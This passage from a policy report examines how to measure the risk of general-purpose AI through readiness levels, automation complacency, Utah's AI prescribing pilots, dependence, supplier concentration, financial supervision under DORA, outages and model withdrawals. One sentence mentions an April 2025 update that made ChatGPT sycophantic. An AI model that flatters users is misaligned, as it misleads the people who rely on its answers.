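| Answer spoken questions in several fields | 7 to 9 |
| Hold open-ended conversations and anticipate what the user needs | 1 to 3 |

They rated language models in a similar way, giving them high levels for text tasks but only levels 3 to 5 for combining text with images, sound and other inputs, and levels 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. These ratings are now badly out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use it each week, many of them for the open-ended conversations in the last row. A readiness rating should therefore always include a date.

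A risk indicator should rate the products that people use, starting with the most common. Rating only the most advanced developer makes sense for a study of what AI can do, since developers copy each other quickly, but it makes less sense for measuring risk. If one company's discharge-letter software is at level 9 but most hospitals have bought a cheaper product at level 6, patients face the risks of the cheaper product.

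The ratings also depend on expert judgement, which is slow and may vary between panels. *RAIL* (2026) presents a program that classifies AI readiness automatically, but automatic classification still requires evidence from each application.

### Levels for machine-learning systems

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a more detailed scale for teams that build AI products. It runs from 0 to 9, and a product must pass a review before it moves up a level. In the early reviews, fellow researchers check the mathematics and the experiments. At level 4, the team must show that the technology works on real data from at least one practical application. At level 6, it must bring the software up to product quality and check that it complies with the law. At level 7, the team integrates the technology into existing systems and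 tests the situations in which an error would matter most.

At level 8, the team shows that the final version works under expected conditions. It may run the software in "shadow mode", handling real inputs without anyone acting on the results. A panel representing everyone with a stake in the product then reviews each requirement and the evidence for it. At level 9, the team deploys the system and monitors it for falling performance and changes in the data it receives. The team records the results on a card that also lists the product's intended use, known weaknesses and assumptions.

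A system's maturity level is that of its least mature part. If the model in the discharge-letter product is at level 9 but the software that retrieves patients' records is at level 5, the product is at level 5. Under this rule, a firm cannot claim that its product is mature merely because it runs on a famous general-purpose model.

Any change to a component of a deployed system returns the system to level 7 or lower. If a provider updated its model four times a year and a hospital supplier needed two months to retest its product each time, the product would be below level 9 for eight months of the year. Few suppliers would keep a product out of use for that long, so many would presumably test less or keep the old model for as long as the provider offered it.

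Lavin and colleagues wrote for teams that can follow a technology from the first idea to deployment, but the evidence about a general-purpose model is split between several organisations. The provider knows how it trained the model, the supplier knows how it built the product, and the hospital finds out what happens to patients. An assessor may need records from all three to assign a level.

### Why maturity can raise or lower risk

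A technology fails less often as it matures, but its users may then stop looking for failures. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call this automation complacency. A doctor who finds an error in one of every 20 letters will probably keep reading carefully, but may begin to skim if the rate falls to one in 200.

The number of errors that get past the checkers is

uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors noticed)

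where the last term is the share of errors that people notice in the outputs they check. Suppose that this is 90%, and that as a tool improves, its users check less of its work and use it more:

| | New tool | Mature tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 50 | 5 |
| Share of outputs checked | 90% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| Outputs per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
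| Uncaught errors per day | 9.5 | 46 |

The mature tool makes a tenth as many errors per output, but uncaught errors per output fall only by about half. Since people now use the tool ten times as much, almost five times as many errors go uncaught each day. The result depends on how much people keep checking. If users still checked 90% of the mature tool's work, only about 1 error per 1,000 outputs would go uncaught, and the daily total would be 9.5, the same as with the new tool. If use had also grown less than tenfold, the daily total would have been lower than with the new tool.

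People may also lose the skills, staff or software they would need to work without a mature tool. The next section covers how to measure this dependence.

A readiness level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the technology's reach. The table below combines the two and shows where three deployments fall: drafting emails, a medical pilot in which doctors supervise the AI, and agents that make payments.

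| | Small reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Low maturity** | *Supervised medical pilot.* Errors are likely, but few patients face them and doctors can catch them. The main danger is that the pilot grows faster than the evidence. | *Agents that make payments.* Errors are likely and can affect many people at once. Spending limits and human approval matter most. |
| **High maturity** | A tool that one firm has used for years to sort its invoices. This is usually a low priority. | *Drafting emails.* Errors are rare for each user, but people may barely read the drafts. The main danger is a new fault that nobody notices. |

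Drafting emails is a mature application because people have used language models for it for years and can read each draft before sending it. If an agent sends the emails itself, the application loses that safeguard and is less mature, even if the model is the same. Payment agents are in the wide-reach column because companies already sell assistants that consumers can use to buy things. Some of these agents may still have few users, but a provider can make the feature available to millions of existing customers in a day.

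The table leaves out how severe a failure would be. A mature program that checks drug doses in thousands of hospitals belongs in the same cell as email drafting, although its errors could kill people. Assessors can use the cell to decide which kind of failure to look for, and the severity to decide how much effort to spend looking.

### Why test scores do not settle readiness

A model can do very well on a test and still not be ready for use. One example card in Lavin and colleagues describes software that helps experts examine images of brain tissue. It classified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy but was only at level 4. Its developers assumed that hospitals would use exactly the same sensor as in training, and a change of image source would mean retraining the whole model. They had not validated it for other diseases, and it still needed a human expert to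 take part.

An average score can also hide where the errors are. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that is right 70% of the time on a standard test. This might be good enough for some uses, but if most of the errors come from one kind of picture, such as noisy ones, the system would be nearly useless to someone with such pictures. They suggest requiring a much higher score, such as 99%, before treating a test as proof of a readiness level. Even then, developers may have tuned the system to the test rather than to the real problem.

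A test provides better evidence the more closely it resembles the real job. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues match some tests of separate components to level 5 and some tests of complete systems to level 6. Tests used for self-driving cars could support level 7, and some competitions that use real cases could support level 8. Level 9 would require evidence from ordinary use.

Even a test score of 99% may be too low for a job that software does very often. An agent that handled 10,000 payments a day and got 1% of them wrong would make 100 mistakes a day. The error rate with real customers could differ from the test result, so a bank would need to measure it in its own payment system before deciding whether the agent was ready.

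### Observable measures of maturity

Several measurements for each application are more useful than a single readiness level, because each measurement can reveal a different problem. The invented figures below describe 40 hospitals that use the discharge-letter product.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitals past the trial stage | 12 of 40 |
| Time in service | 14 months, including 6 weeks with the current model |
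| Serious errors | 3 per 1,000 letters |
| Model changes in the past year | 4 |
| Share of letters that a doctor checks | 85% in the first month, 40% now |

The share of projects past the trial stage shows whether organisations trust a technology enough to use it routinely. In the Eurobarometer survey, for example, most of the firms that reported using AI or algorithmic management described their use as limited and experimental. Counting all of them as users would reflect the technology's spread fairly well but overstate its maturity.

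This measure can also rise without any new adoption. If 16 of the 28 hospitals still running trials abandoned them, the share past the trial stage would rise from 30% to 50%. Whoever publishes the figure should also publish the number of abandoned trials.

Time in service indicates maturity only if the technology has stayed much the same. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years when an OpenAI update in April 2025 made it sycophantic. For the discharge-letter product, the six weeks with the current model are more informative than the full 14 months in service. However, fewer model changes aren't always better, since some updates fix dangerous faults. The supplier should record what it tested after each update and how long the tests took.

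Error rates have to be measured on the real task, using a random sample that includes outputs nobody would otherwise check. Suppose the hospitals count only the errors that doctors report, and doctors notice 90% of the errors in the letters they check. With 3 serious errors per 1,000 letters, doctors would report 2.3 if they checked 85% of letters and 1.1 if they checked 40%. The product would appear about twice as safe only because doctors were checking fewer letters.

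The share of outputs that a person checks is a useful indicator, but clicking "approve" can count as a check even if the person has read nothing. A hospital where doctors check letters drafted by an AI model could test them by planting known errors in a few letters and removing the errors before the letters go out. If the doctors found 45 of 50 planted errors in January and 30 of 50 in June, their checking would have become less reliable, even if they still opened every letter. Replacing the doctors with a second AI model may not solve the problem, because the second model may accept errors that it would also make.

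Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are rare and easy to miss. An example is a patient who receives the wrong dose after leaving hospital because of an error in a discharge letter written by software. A year without a reported incident is weak evidence that the software is safe if only a few hundred patients received its letters, or if nobody could have traced a wrong dose back to it.

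### Utah's staged review of AI prescribing

The US state of Utah lets doctors supervise an AI less closely as it matures. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the software's decisions afterwards, and beyond that point they check a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

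The pilot's application is narrow, so its readiness is easier to judge. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from the usual rules for 12 months, and only for services in its approved proposal. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude liability for medical harm from the software's outputs, so the company has a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the required checks become lighter.

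In an earlier and larger pilot in Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

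How much such a review can reveal depends on how rare the errors are. The table shows the chance that at least one error occurs among the patients whose cases doctors review, assuming one prescription for each patient:

| True error rate | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

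After 500 patients, Nolla's doctors will almost certainly have had a chance to see any error that affects one patient in 100, but probably not one that affects one in 1,000. If they find no errors in those 500 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. That evidence may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, but it would be weak for drugs that can kill in the wrong dose.

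The first results from Doctronic also show why it matters how reviewers define an error. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of those recommendations. Both doctors therefore disagreed with the other 3%. If their disagreements were independent, each doctor would have disagreed with the AI about 17% of the time, since 0.17 × 0.17 is roughly 0.03. If they always disagreed about the same cases, the figure would be 3%. The 97% result is therefore consistent with both a very reliable system and one that an individual doctor would overrule in about one case out of six.

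In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the decision to a doctor. Reviewers thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious. Unnecessary referrals waste patients' time and money, but they are the safer mistake in a new system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the reviewers were the company's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

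Some critics object to the design of these pilots. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injured patients. In April, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and noted that similar pilots would follow. Six months later, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported three new pilots, including Nolla's.

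Staged review still has an advantage over a fixed trial period. If few patients sign up, doctors go on checking every case for longer, whereas a six-month trial would end on the same day whether ten patients had signed up or 10,000. But a count of patients measures only experience, so the rule also needs a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage and a way back to full review. By Lavin and colleagues' standard, a new model would be one reason to return to full review. If an update raised the error rate to 2% when the company was issuing 5,000 prescriptions a week, doctors who checked 50 at random each week would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. By the end of that week, about 100 patients would have received a faulty prescription.

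### Whether a model's provider should assess readiness

A code for model providers has good reason to leave out readiness, because readiness is a property of an application, and a general-purpose model may have thousands of applications. A provider that sells access through an API can see requests and answers, but it rarely learns whether a doctor corrected a letter or what happened to the patient. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the hospital uses it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed readiness, but it also aimed to avoid unnecessary proxies, and an average readiness level across all of a model's uses would be a poor proxy.

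Requiring a certain readiness level could also distort how companies describe their products. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when funders ask for a high level, researchers may be tempted to solve a very narrow version of a problem. Similarly, a provider could claim a high level for "summarising routine letters in English" while its customers used the model for every kind of medical document.

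However, a provider's lack of knowledge isn't a complete excuse. The safety chapter of the final Code (Samwald et al.) covers models, not AI systems, but it still calls for providers to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model. Providers must also test a model in conditions that match its expected use. To identify those conditions, they look at the products they plan or are considering. They also look at products built on similar models, if they know of them and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model.

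The final Code's item on inappropriate use concerns models that do not match their applications, which is only part of the old idea of readiness. One hospital might use a model to check drug doses after tests have shown that it often gets them wrong, which is a clear mismatch. A second might use a model that nobody has tested on drug doses, which is a readiness problem but not a known mismatch. A third might use a well-tested model whose results its pharmacists no longer check. That model suits the job, and the danger comes from the way people use it. The Code lists the level of human oversight as a separate source of risk, so a provider could consider the third case there, but no item clearly covers the second.

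Providers could fill this gap without grading every application. For the few uses in which a failure could kill people or stop essential services, a provider could ask its largest customers whether they have measured the error rate on the real task, when they last did so, and whether the model has changed since. If a customer had never measured it, that would be a warning sign even without proof that the model was unsuitable.

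## Measuring dependence and concentration

Suppose 300 doctors at each of two hospitals use the same model every day. Doctors at the first use it to polish emails, while at the second it writes all the discharge letters and the hospital no longer employs typists. The user count is the same at both hospitals, but if the model stopped working, only the second would struggle to send patients home.

Röttger and colleagues left critical settings such as hospitals out of their study of reach. Four measures can help fill this gap: the share of critical functions that rely on a model, the time and cost of switching, whether a tested fallback exists, and concentration.

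### The share of critical functions that rely on a model

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its definition also works outside finance.

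To apply the definition, an organisation lists its critical functions and traces the products and models behind each one. It then works out what would happen if the model stopped for an hour, a day or a week. The answers for a bank with 20 critical functions might look like this:

| Question about the model | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function use it at all? | 8 | 40% |
| Would the function fail within an hour without it? | 1 | 5% |
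| Within a day? | 3 | 15% |
| Within a week? | 6 | 30% |

The 40% figure measures use, while the other figures measure dependence. In an interruption, a payment check may fail at once, whereas staff can put off a compliance report for days. Any published figure should therefore state how long the interruption lasts.

Managers can easily get these answers wrong. They may not know that a product they bought contains the model, or may assume that staff could take over work that nobody has done by hand for two years. The Financial Stability Board suggests comparing firms' answers with their recovery plans and the maps that some banks keep of the systems behind their critical operations. It also advises repeating the assessment, because a service can become critical as a firm uses it more.

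### The time and cost of switching

The time needed to switch models matters mainly relative to how long the organisation can manage without the model. Suppose a hospital can cope with handwritten discharge letters for three days. The table shows how long switching might take if the hospital started from nothing, and how long it might take if the hospital had already tested a second model and signed a contract for it.

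| Step | Starting from nothing | Second model ready |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model and sign a contract | 20 days | None |
| Change the software and the instructions to the model | 5 days | 1 day |
| Test the new version on real records | 40 days | None |
| Train staff | 5 days | 1 day |
| Total | 70 days | 2 days |

The unprepared hospital would be in difficulty for 67 days, while the prepared one would have a day to spare. The same two models are on the market in both cases, so a list of available alternatives would not show this difference.

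Staying prepared to switch to a second model costs money, because that model also changes and needs new tests. If each round of tests cost €25,000 and the model changed four times a year, testing would cost €100,000 a year. That is a lot for one hospital, but a software vendor with 400 hospitals as customers could run each round once for all of them, at €250 per hospital per year. It therefore makes sense to ask both vendors and the organisations that use their products about switching.

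An organisation can use past projects, contract notice periods and the time it took to approve its current model to estimate how long switching to another would take. A timed exercise is better evidence, since estimates tend to leave out steps such as legal approval. The result applies only to the function assessed. A hospital that would take a long time to replace one model might need only an afternoon to replace the one that polishes its emails.

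### A tested fallback

A fallback is whatever keeps the work going in the meantime. It may be another model, older software or people working by hand. An organisation can test one by switching the model off for a few hours at a quiet time and recording how much of the normal work gets done:

delayed work = normal daily work × days without the model × (1 − share the fallback can handle)

If a hospital group uses a model to write the 400 letters it sends each day, and its doctors can write 60% of them by hand, a three-day interruption delays 480 letters. A second model that can handle 95% of the work would reduce the number to 60. But if both models run on the same cloud service and that service fails, the doctors are the only fallback and 480 letters are delayed.

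A useful survey question would be "When did you last run this function without the model, and how much of the work got done?" More firms would say yes if asked whether they have a contingency plan, but their answers would be less informative. The survey should also ask how long the fallback can last, because doctors who manage 60% of the letters for a day by staying late may not keep that up for a month.

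Fallbacks that work for each organisation separately may fail when they all need them at once. Suppose one provider handles 60% of a sector's requests and two rivals handle the rest. If the largest provider stopped, the rivals would have to handle two and a half times their usual traffic. A drill by a single organisation cannot show whether they have the capacity. A regulator would have to ask the rivals how much capacity they could add within an hour, and whether they had promised the same spare capacity to several customers.

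### Concentration at each layer

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets. It is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, which gives large suppliers more weight. The index is 10,000 (100²) when one supplier has the whole market and 100 when a hundred suppliers have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same score.

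Suppose three applications each have a third of the market for discharge letters. Two of them run on the same model, and all three run on the same cloud service.

| Layer | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 3,333 | 3 |
| Models | 66.7%, 33.3% | 5,556 | 1.8 |
| Cloud services | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

A hospital can choose between the three competing applications, but one fault in the cloud service they share could stop them all. The index therefore needs to be calculated separately for each layer of the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes five layers for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content): chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications. It considers the market for specialised chips the most concentrated. However, a chip shortage would mostly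 limit growth, while a cloud failure can stop a service within seconds, so the layer with the highest score isn't always the most urgent.

The index also depends on how the market is defined, and an index for the whole economy can hide concentration within sectors. Suppose that hospitals, banks and power companies make equal use of AI, but every hospital uses one model, every bank a second and every power company a third. The index is 3,333 across the three sectors combined but 10,000 within each sector, and a failure of the hospitals' model would affect every hospital in the country.

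Revenue shares are the easiest to find, but shares of critical functions are more relevant to systemic risk. A model that earns little revenue may be the one used to check drug doses. A concentration index also treats separate suppliers as independent, although their models may make the same errors.

### What financial supervisors measure

Financial supervisors have done the most work on measuring dependence and concentration, because they already monitored banks' reliance on outside technology companies. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its October report proposed indicators for each part of the problem. The right-hand column of the table below gives a weakness of each group of indicators.

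| Question | Main proposed indicators | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How critical are the services? | Registers of critical AI services; services named in firms' recovery plans | Firms judge for themselves what is critical |
| How concentrated is supply? | Critical services supported by one provider or closely connected ones; market shares at each layer | Firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |
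| How easy is it to switch? | Switching time and cost; number of competing providers; relative price and performance | Price and performance are easy to find but leave out the work of integration |
| How important are the firms affected? | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI services; their share of the sector's assets | The firms may all use different suppliers |

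The Board also proposes counting how many firms use each widely used model. It lists this count among the signs that markets might move together, since firms with the same model may buy and sell at the same time. The count would also help to measure dependence.

Most of these figures do not exist yet. The Board found that many authorities ask firms how many AI applications they use and how many come from outside suppliers, but only a few ask which applications are critical. It found little evidence that anyone was assessing in depth how easily firms could switch suppliers. Fewer than half the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often.

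Some of the gaps come from inconsistent definitions. When banks buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own. A sector could therefore appear less dependent on suppliers just because more banks had started adapting the models they bought. Many of the surveys are voluntary, and they generally leave out the AI companies. Contract registers can miss models that banks have downloaded.

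### The British survey

The most detailed public figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. They published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire.

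Outside suppliers implemented 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Reliance on suppliers appears to have grown fastest where a failure would do the most damage. Part of the rise may come from changes in which firms responded, and the regulators warned against direct comparisons between years.

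The Financial Stability Board reports from the 2024 survey that firms rated about 16% of the systems from outside suppliers as highly material. This is compatible with the 35% for the same year, which is the share of highly material systems that came from outside suppliers. For every 1,000 systems, suppliers had implemented about 330, of which about 53 were highly material. Those 53 made up 35% of the roughly 150 highly material systems. A regulator who wants to know what would stop if suppliers failed should use the 35%, and one who wants to know how many supplier contracts need close attention should use the 16%.

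The survey also asks firms to name their suppliers. In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of cloud providers named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The share for model providers was 18% in 2022.

The combined share of the top three suppliers gives only a range for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the three cloud providers were equally large and all the others tiny, their 79% share would give an index of about 2,080. If one provider had nearly all of the 79%, the index would approach 6,240. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the cloud market is above that threshold in either case. The 44% share for models in 2024 gives a range of about 650 to 1,940, which includes the threshold. Publishing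 the index would remove this uncertainty without naming any supplier.

Counting relationships can also understate concentration. If a bank runs all its critical systems on one cloud service and keeps a small trial account with another, the two relationships count equally.

In its response to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026, the Bank of England said that it and the Financial Conduct Authority had set up a group of firms and officials that was working on concentration risks, including those from outside providers of AI models.

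### When a supplier becomes critical in law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, covers technology failures in finance. It allows European supervisors to designate a technology company as critical and then oversee it directly. Article 31 of the law sets out four considerations:

- the effect on financial services if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number of firms that use it and the value of their assets;
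- the importance of those firms to the financial system;
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace, given the lack of real alternatives and the difficulty of moving data and work elsewhere.

A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for some aspects of dependence on a supplier. Under the main threshold, supervisors consider whether the firms that rely on a supplier for critical or important functions make up at least 10% of their category, such as banks or insurers, by number and by total assets.

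The percentage of banks that rely on a model for critical functions can differ widely from the percentage of bank assets they hold. Suppose that there are 4,000 banks. One model supports critical functions at 300 large banks, which are 7.5% of the total but hold 60% of the assets. Another does so at 800 small banks, which are 20% of the total but hold 3% of the assets. Either percentage alone would miss one of these models.

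This approach has three advantages over the AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users. It counts reliance for important work instead of registration. It also includes firms that rely on a supplier indirectly, through subcontractors, so a model that reached thousands of banks through 50 software vendors would still be counted. And because the cut-off is a share, it does not become steadily easier to reach as AI use grows. But the method depends on the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep, and hospitals and power companies have no exact equivalent.

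In November 2025, European supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the supervisors would have over American cloud providers, even though the list names some of their EU subsidiaries.

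As of early December 2026, specialist AI developers still appear to be outside the regime, but officials expect this to change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that such companies could come under direct supervision. Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation.

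The British equivalent is the regime for "critical third parties", which the Treasury designates and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists all nine designated firms. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July 2026, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a stand-alone developer of AI models.

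Some of the companies on both lists sell access to models through their cloud services. But the British regime covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so the designation of Google Cloud, for example, does not by itself mean that regulators are examining Google's Gemini models.

Model developers may be missing from these lists because banks do not yet rely on them for critical work. The Financial Stability Board's finding of limited use of generative AI in critical functions in 2025 supports this explanation. But the lists also depend on registers that may record the cloud provider or software vendor but not the model developer. The lack of a designation is therefore weak evidence that dependence is low.

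Reports of past incidents help show how often suppliers fail. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) says that outside companies caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* puts the share at about one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks. These figures cover technology suppliers of all kinds, so to learn anything about AI from them, supervisors would need incident reports that record whether a model was involved and which one.

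### Outages as natural experiments

An outage shows what users do when a model becomes unavailable without warning. The best evidence comes from comparing people who lost access with similar people who did not, or outage hours with ordinary hours.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) studied how ChatGPT outages affected the stock market in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a working paper that the Financial Stability Board cites. They found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices all changed when ChatGPT was down. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT and did not fully replace it within hours. The finding does not show that the outages harmed anyone, since an investor who trades less for an afternoon may lose nothing.

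A longer test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in response to an intervention by the country's data protection authority. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing website GitHub. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Losing a tool therefore need not reduce output, at least in the short run. However, ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers had had little time to become dependent on it, and some may have got around the block.

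The major outages of 2025 are better evidence of shared infrastructure than of how much users lost. A fault disrupted ChatGPT for much of 10 June. On 20 October, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia affected banks, government websites and apps, including some in Britain. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. Someone who kept Claude as a fallback for ChatGPT could have lost both, even though the chatbots come from rival companies and run on different models, and those models had not failed.

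The companies involved can measure how long an outage lasts and how many requests fail, and websites that collect complaints can show when users noticed, but neither measures how much work stopped. Accounts of offices sending staff home or programmers waiting for a chatbot to return are anecdotes, and people who quickly switched to another tool had less reason to post about the outage.

A researcher who wanted to measure the loss would also have to track output after the service returned. If a firm's output falls by 30% during a four-hour outage and is then 10% above normal for twelve hours, the firm has made up all the lost work. That may be enough for a company that writes advertisements, but an emergency department can't wait twelve hours to treat a heart attack.

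For the same reason, an annual availability figure does not reveal much about risk. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a hospital can manage without it for four hours at a time, 44 one-hour outages may do little harm, but a single 44-hour outage would leave it without an adequate service for 40 hours. Regulators should ask providers for the length of each outage as well as the total.

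### Withdrawals and lost suppliers

A provider can also withdraw a model permanently. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026, saying only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

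That percentage is one of the few published numbers about attachment to a particular model, but it is hard to interpret. If the base was 800 million people, it would represent 800,000 of them. It may understate attachment, because users without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o, and overstate dependence, because many people who preferred the model could have done the same work with another. The protests show that some users cared a great deal about the change, but not how many had to stop doing something important.

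The case also shows a limit of using test scores to measure how easily one model can replace another. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on standard tests of ability, but it was a poor substitute for some users. A firm may have a similar problem if it has spent months tailoring its prompts to an older model.

Organisations have also lost suppliers at short notice. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of programming software. Windsurf said it had received less than five days' notice. It obtained some capacity from other companies that host Claude, promoted Google's Gemini to its users and let some of them connect their own Anthropic accounts. The product survived, which suggests that a software company with several suppliers can adapt within days. But the customers had chosen Windsurf partly for its access to Claude, and there is no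 public measurement of how much worse their work became.

A government agency may need much longer to switch models. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and gave the military six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The six-month deadline is evidence of how long officials thought a replacement might take, not of how long it took. Still, the contrast with Windsurf's few days suggests that switching time depends at least as much on the customer as on the model.

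### Do many similar models make switching easy?

Some people doubt that dependence on a single model is a serious problem. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and many accept requests in much the same format, so a programmer may be able to replace one with another in an afternoon. Firms can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can switch them off. According to the Financial Stability Board, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on one public leaderboard had open-source licences in July 2025. On this view, even a model with a huge market share may pose little danger, because its users can easily replace it.

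Not all users of a popular model depend on it, because for many uses they can easily switch models. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can open another one, and a firm that drafts emails with a model can check the replacement's work as it goes.

The argument is weaker for critical functions, where most of the switching time may go on testing and approval. In the hospital example, changing the software and instructions took five of the 70 days. Even if perfect substitutes were available at half the price, the hospital would still have to show that the new model handled its records safely. AI agents may make switching harder because they connect to more of a firm's tools. The Financial Stability Board warns that this could increase reliance on the companies that develop the agents. It also points out that large technology companies sell models, cloud services and chips together, sometimes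 with prices or conditions that discourage customers from mixing suppliers.

When a model's servers are down, a rival with a similar design and the same strengths is an excellent replacement. But switching may not help if the model gets a certain kind of question wrong, because the rival may give the same wrong answers. A fallback test should therefore include cases that the first model got wrong.

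The Board notes that firms with too many providers can end up with complex systems that are hard to manage. Form3, one of the companies that the British Treasury designated in November, runs its payment services on several cloud providers at once. This protects it if any one of them fails, but a small firm might not have the staff to run such a system well. Open-weight models likewise replace dependence on a provider with dependence on the firm's own engineers and computers, or on a cloud company that hosts the model.

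Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper from techUK, a British trade association, on how more choice of AI and cloud suppliers could help the financial sector. More choice would make a fallback easier to prepare, but firms would still have to prepare one. Supervisors could find out how many have done so by asking a sample of banks to run one critical function on their second-choice model for a day. A high market share would be much less worrying if most of them managed it, but having many models on the market would offer little protection if most needed months to get ready.

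## Combining indicators and setting thresholds

A regulator that knows how many people and firms use a model, and how many critical functions rely on it, still has to decide whether the model should come under stricter rules. It can use a single trigger, a presumption that the provider may rebut, a weighted score, or case-by-case judgement based on a list of criteria.

### Four designs

A single trigger is the easiest to apply. If stricter duties began at 10 million monthly users in the EU, providers could tell whether they were covered and could dispute little except the user count. But the duties would apply to a model with 10.1 million users and not to one with 9.9 million, regardless of any other difference between them. They would cover a popular recipe assistant but not a model that checks drug doses in 400 hospitals and has too few users to qualify.

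A presumption also starts from a number, but the provider can show that the number is misleading in its case. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider whose model meets the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations can send its arguments with its notification, supported by evidence such as test results. It keeps its stricter duties unless the Commission accepts them. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view the risk they are meant to reduce is still there. This process gives the provider a reason to share the evidence, most of which it holds. A presumption based on user numbers would need its own rule about which arguments can rebut it. The provider could offer proof that most of the 10 million users only ask for recipes, but not a promise to monitor them, since monitoring is a safeguard.

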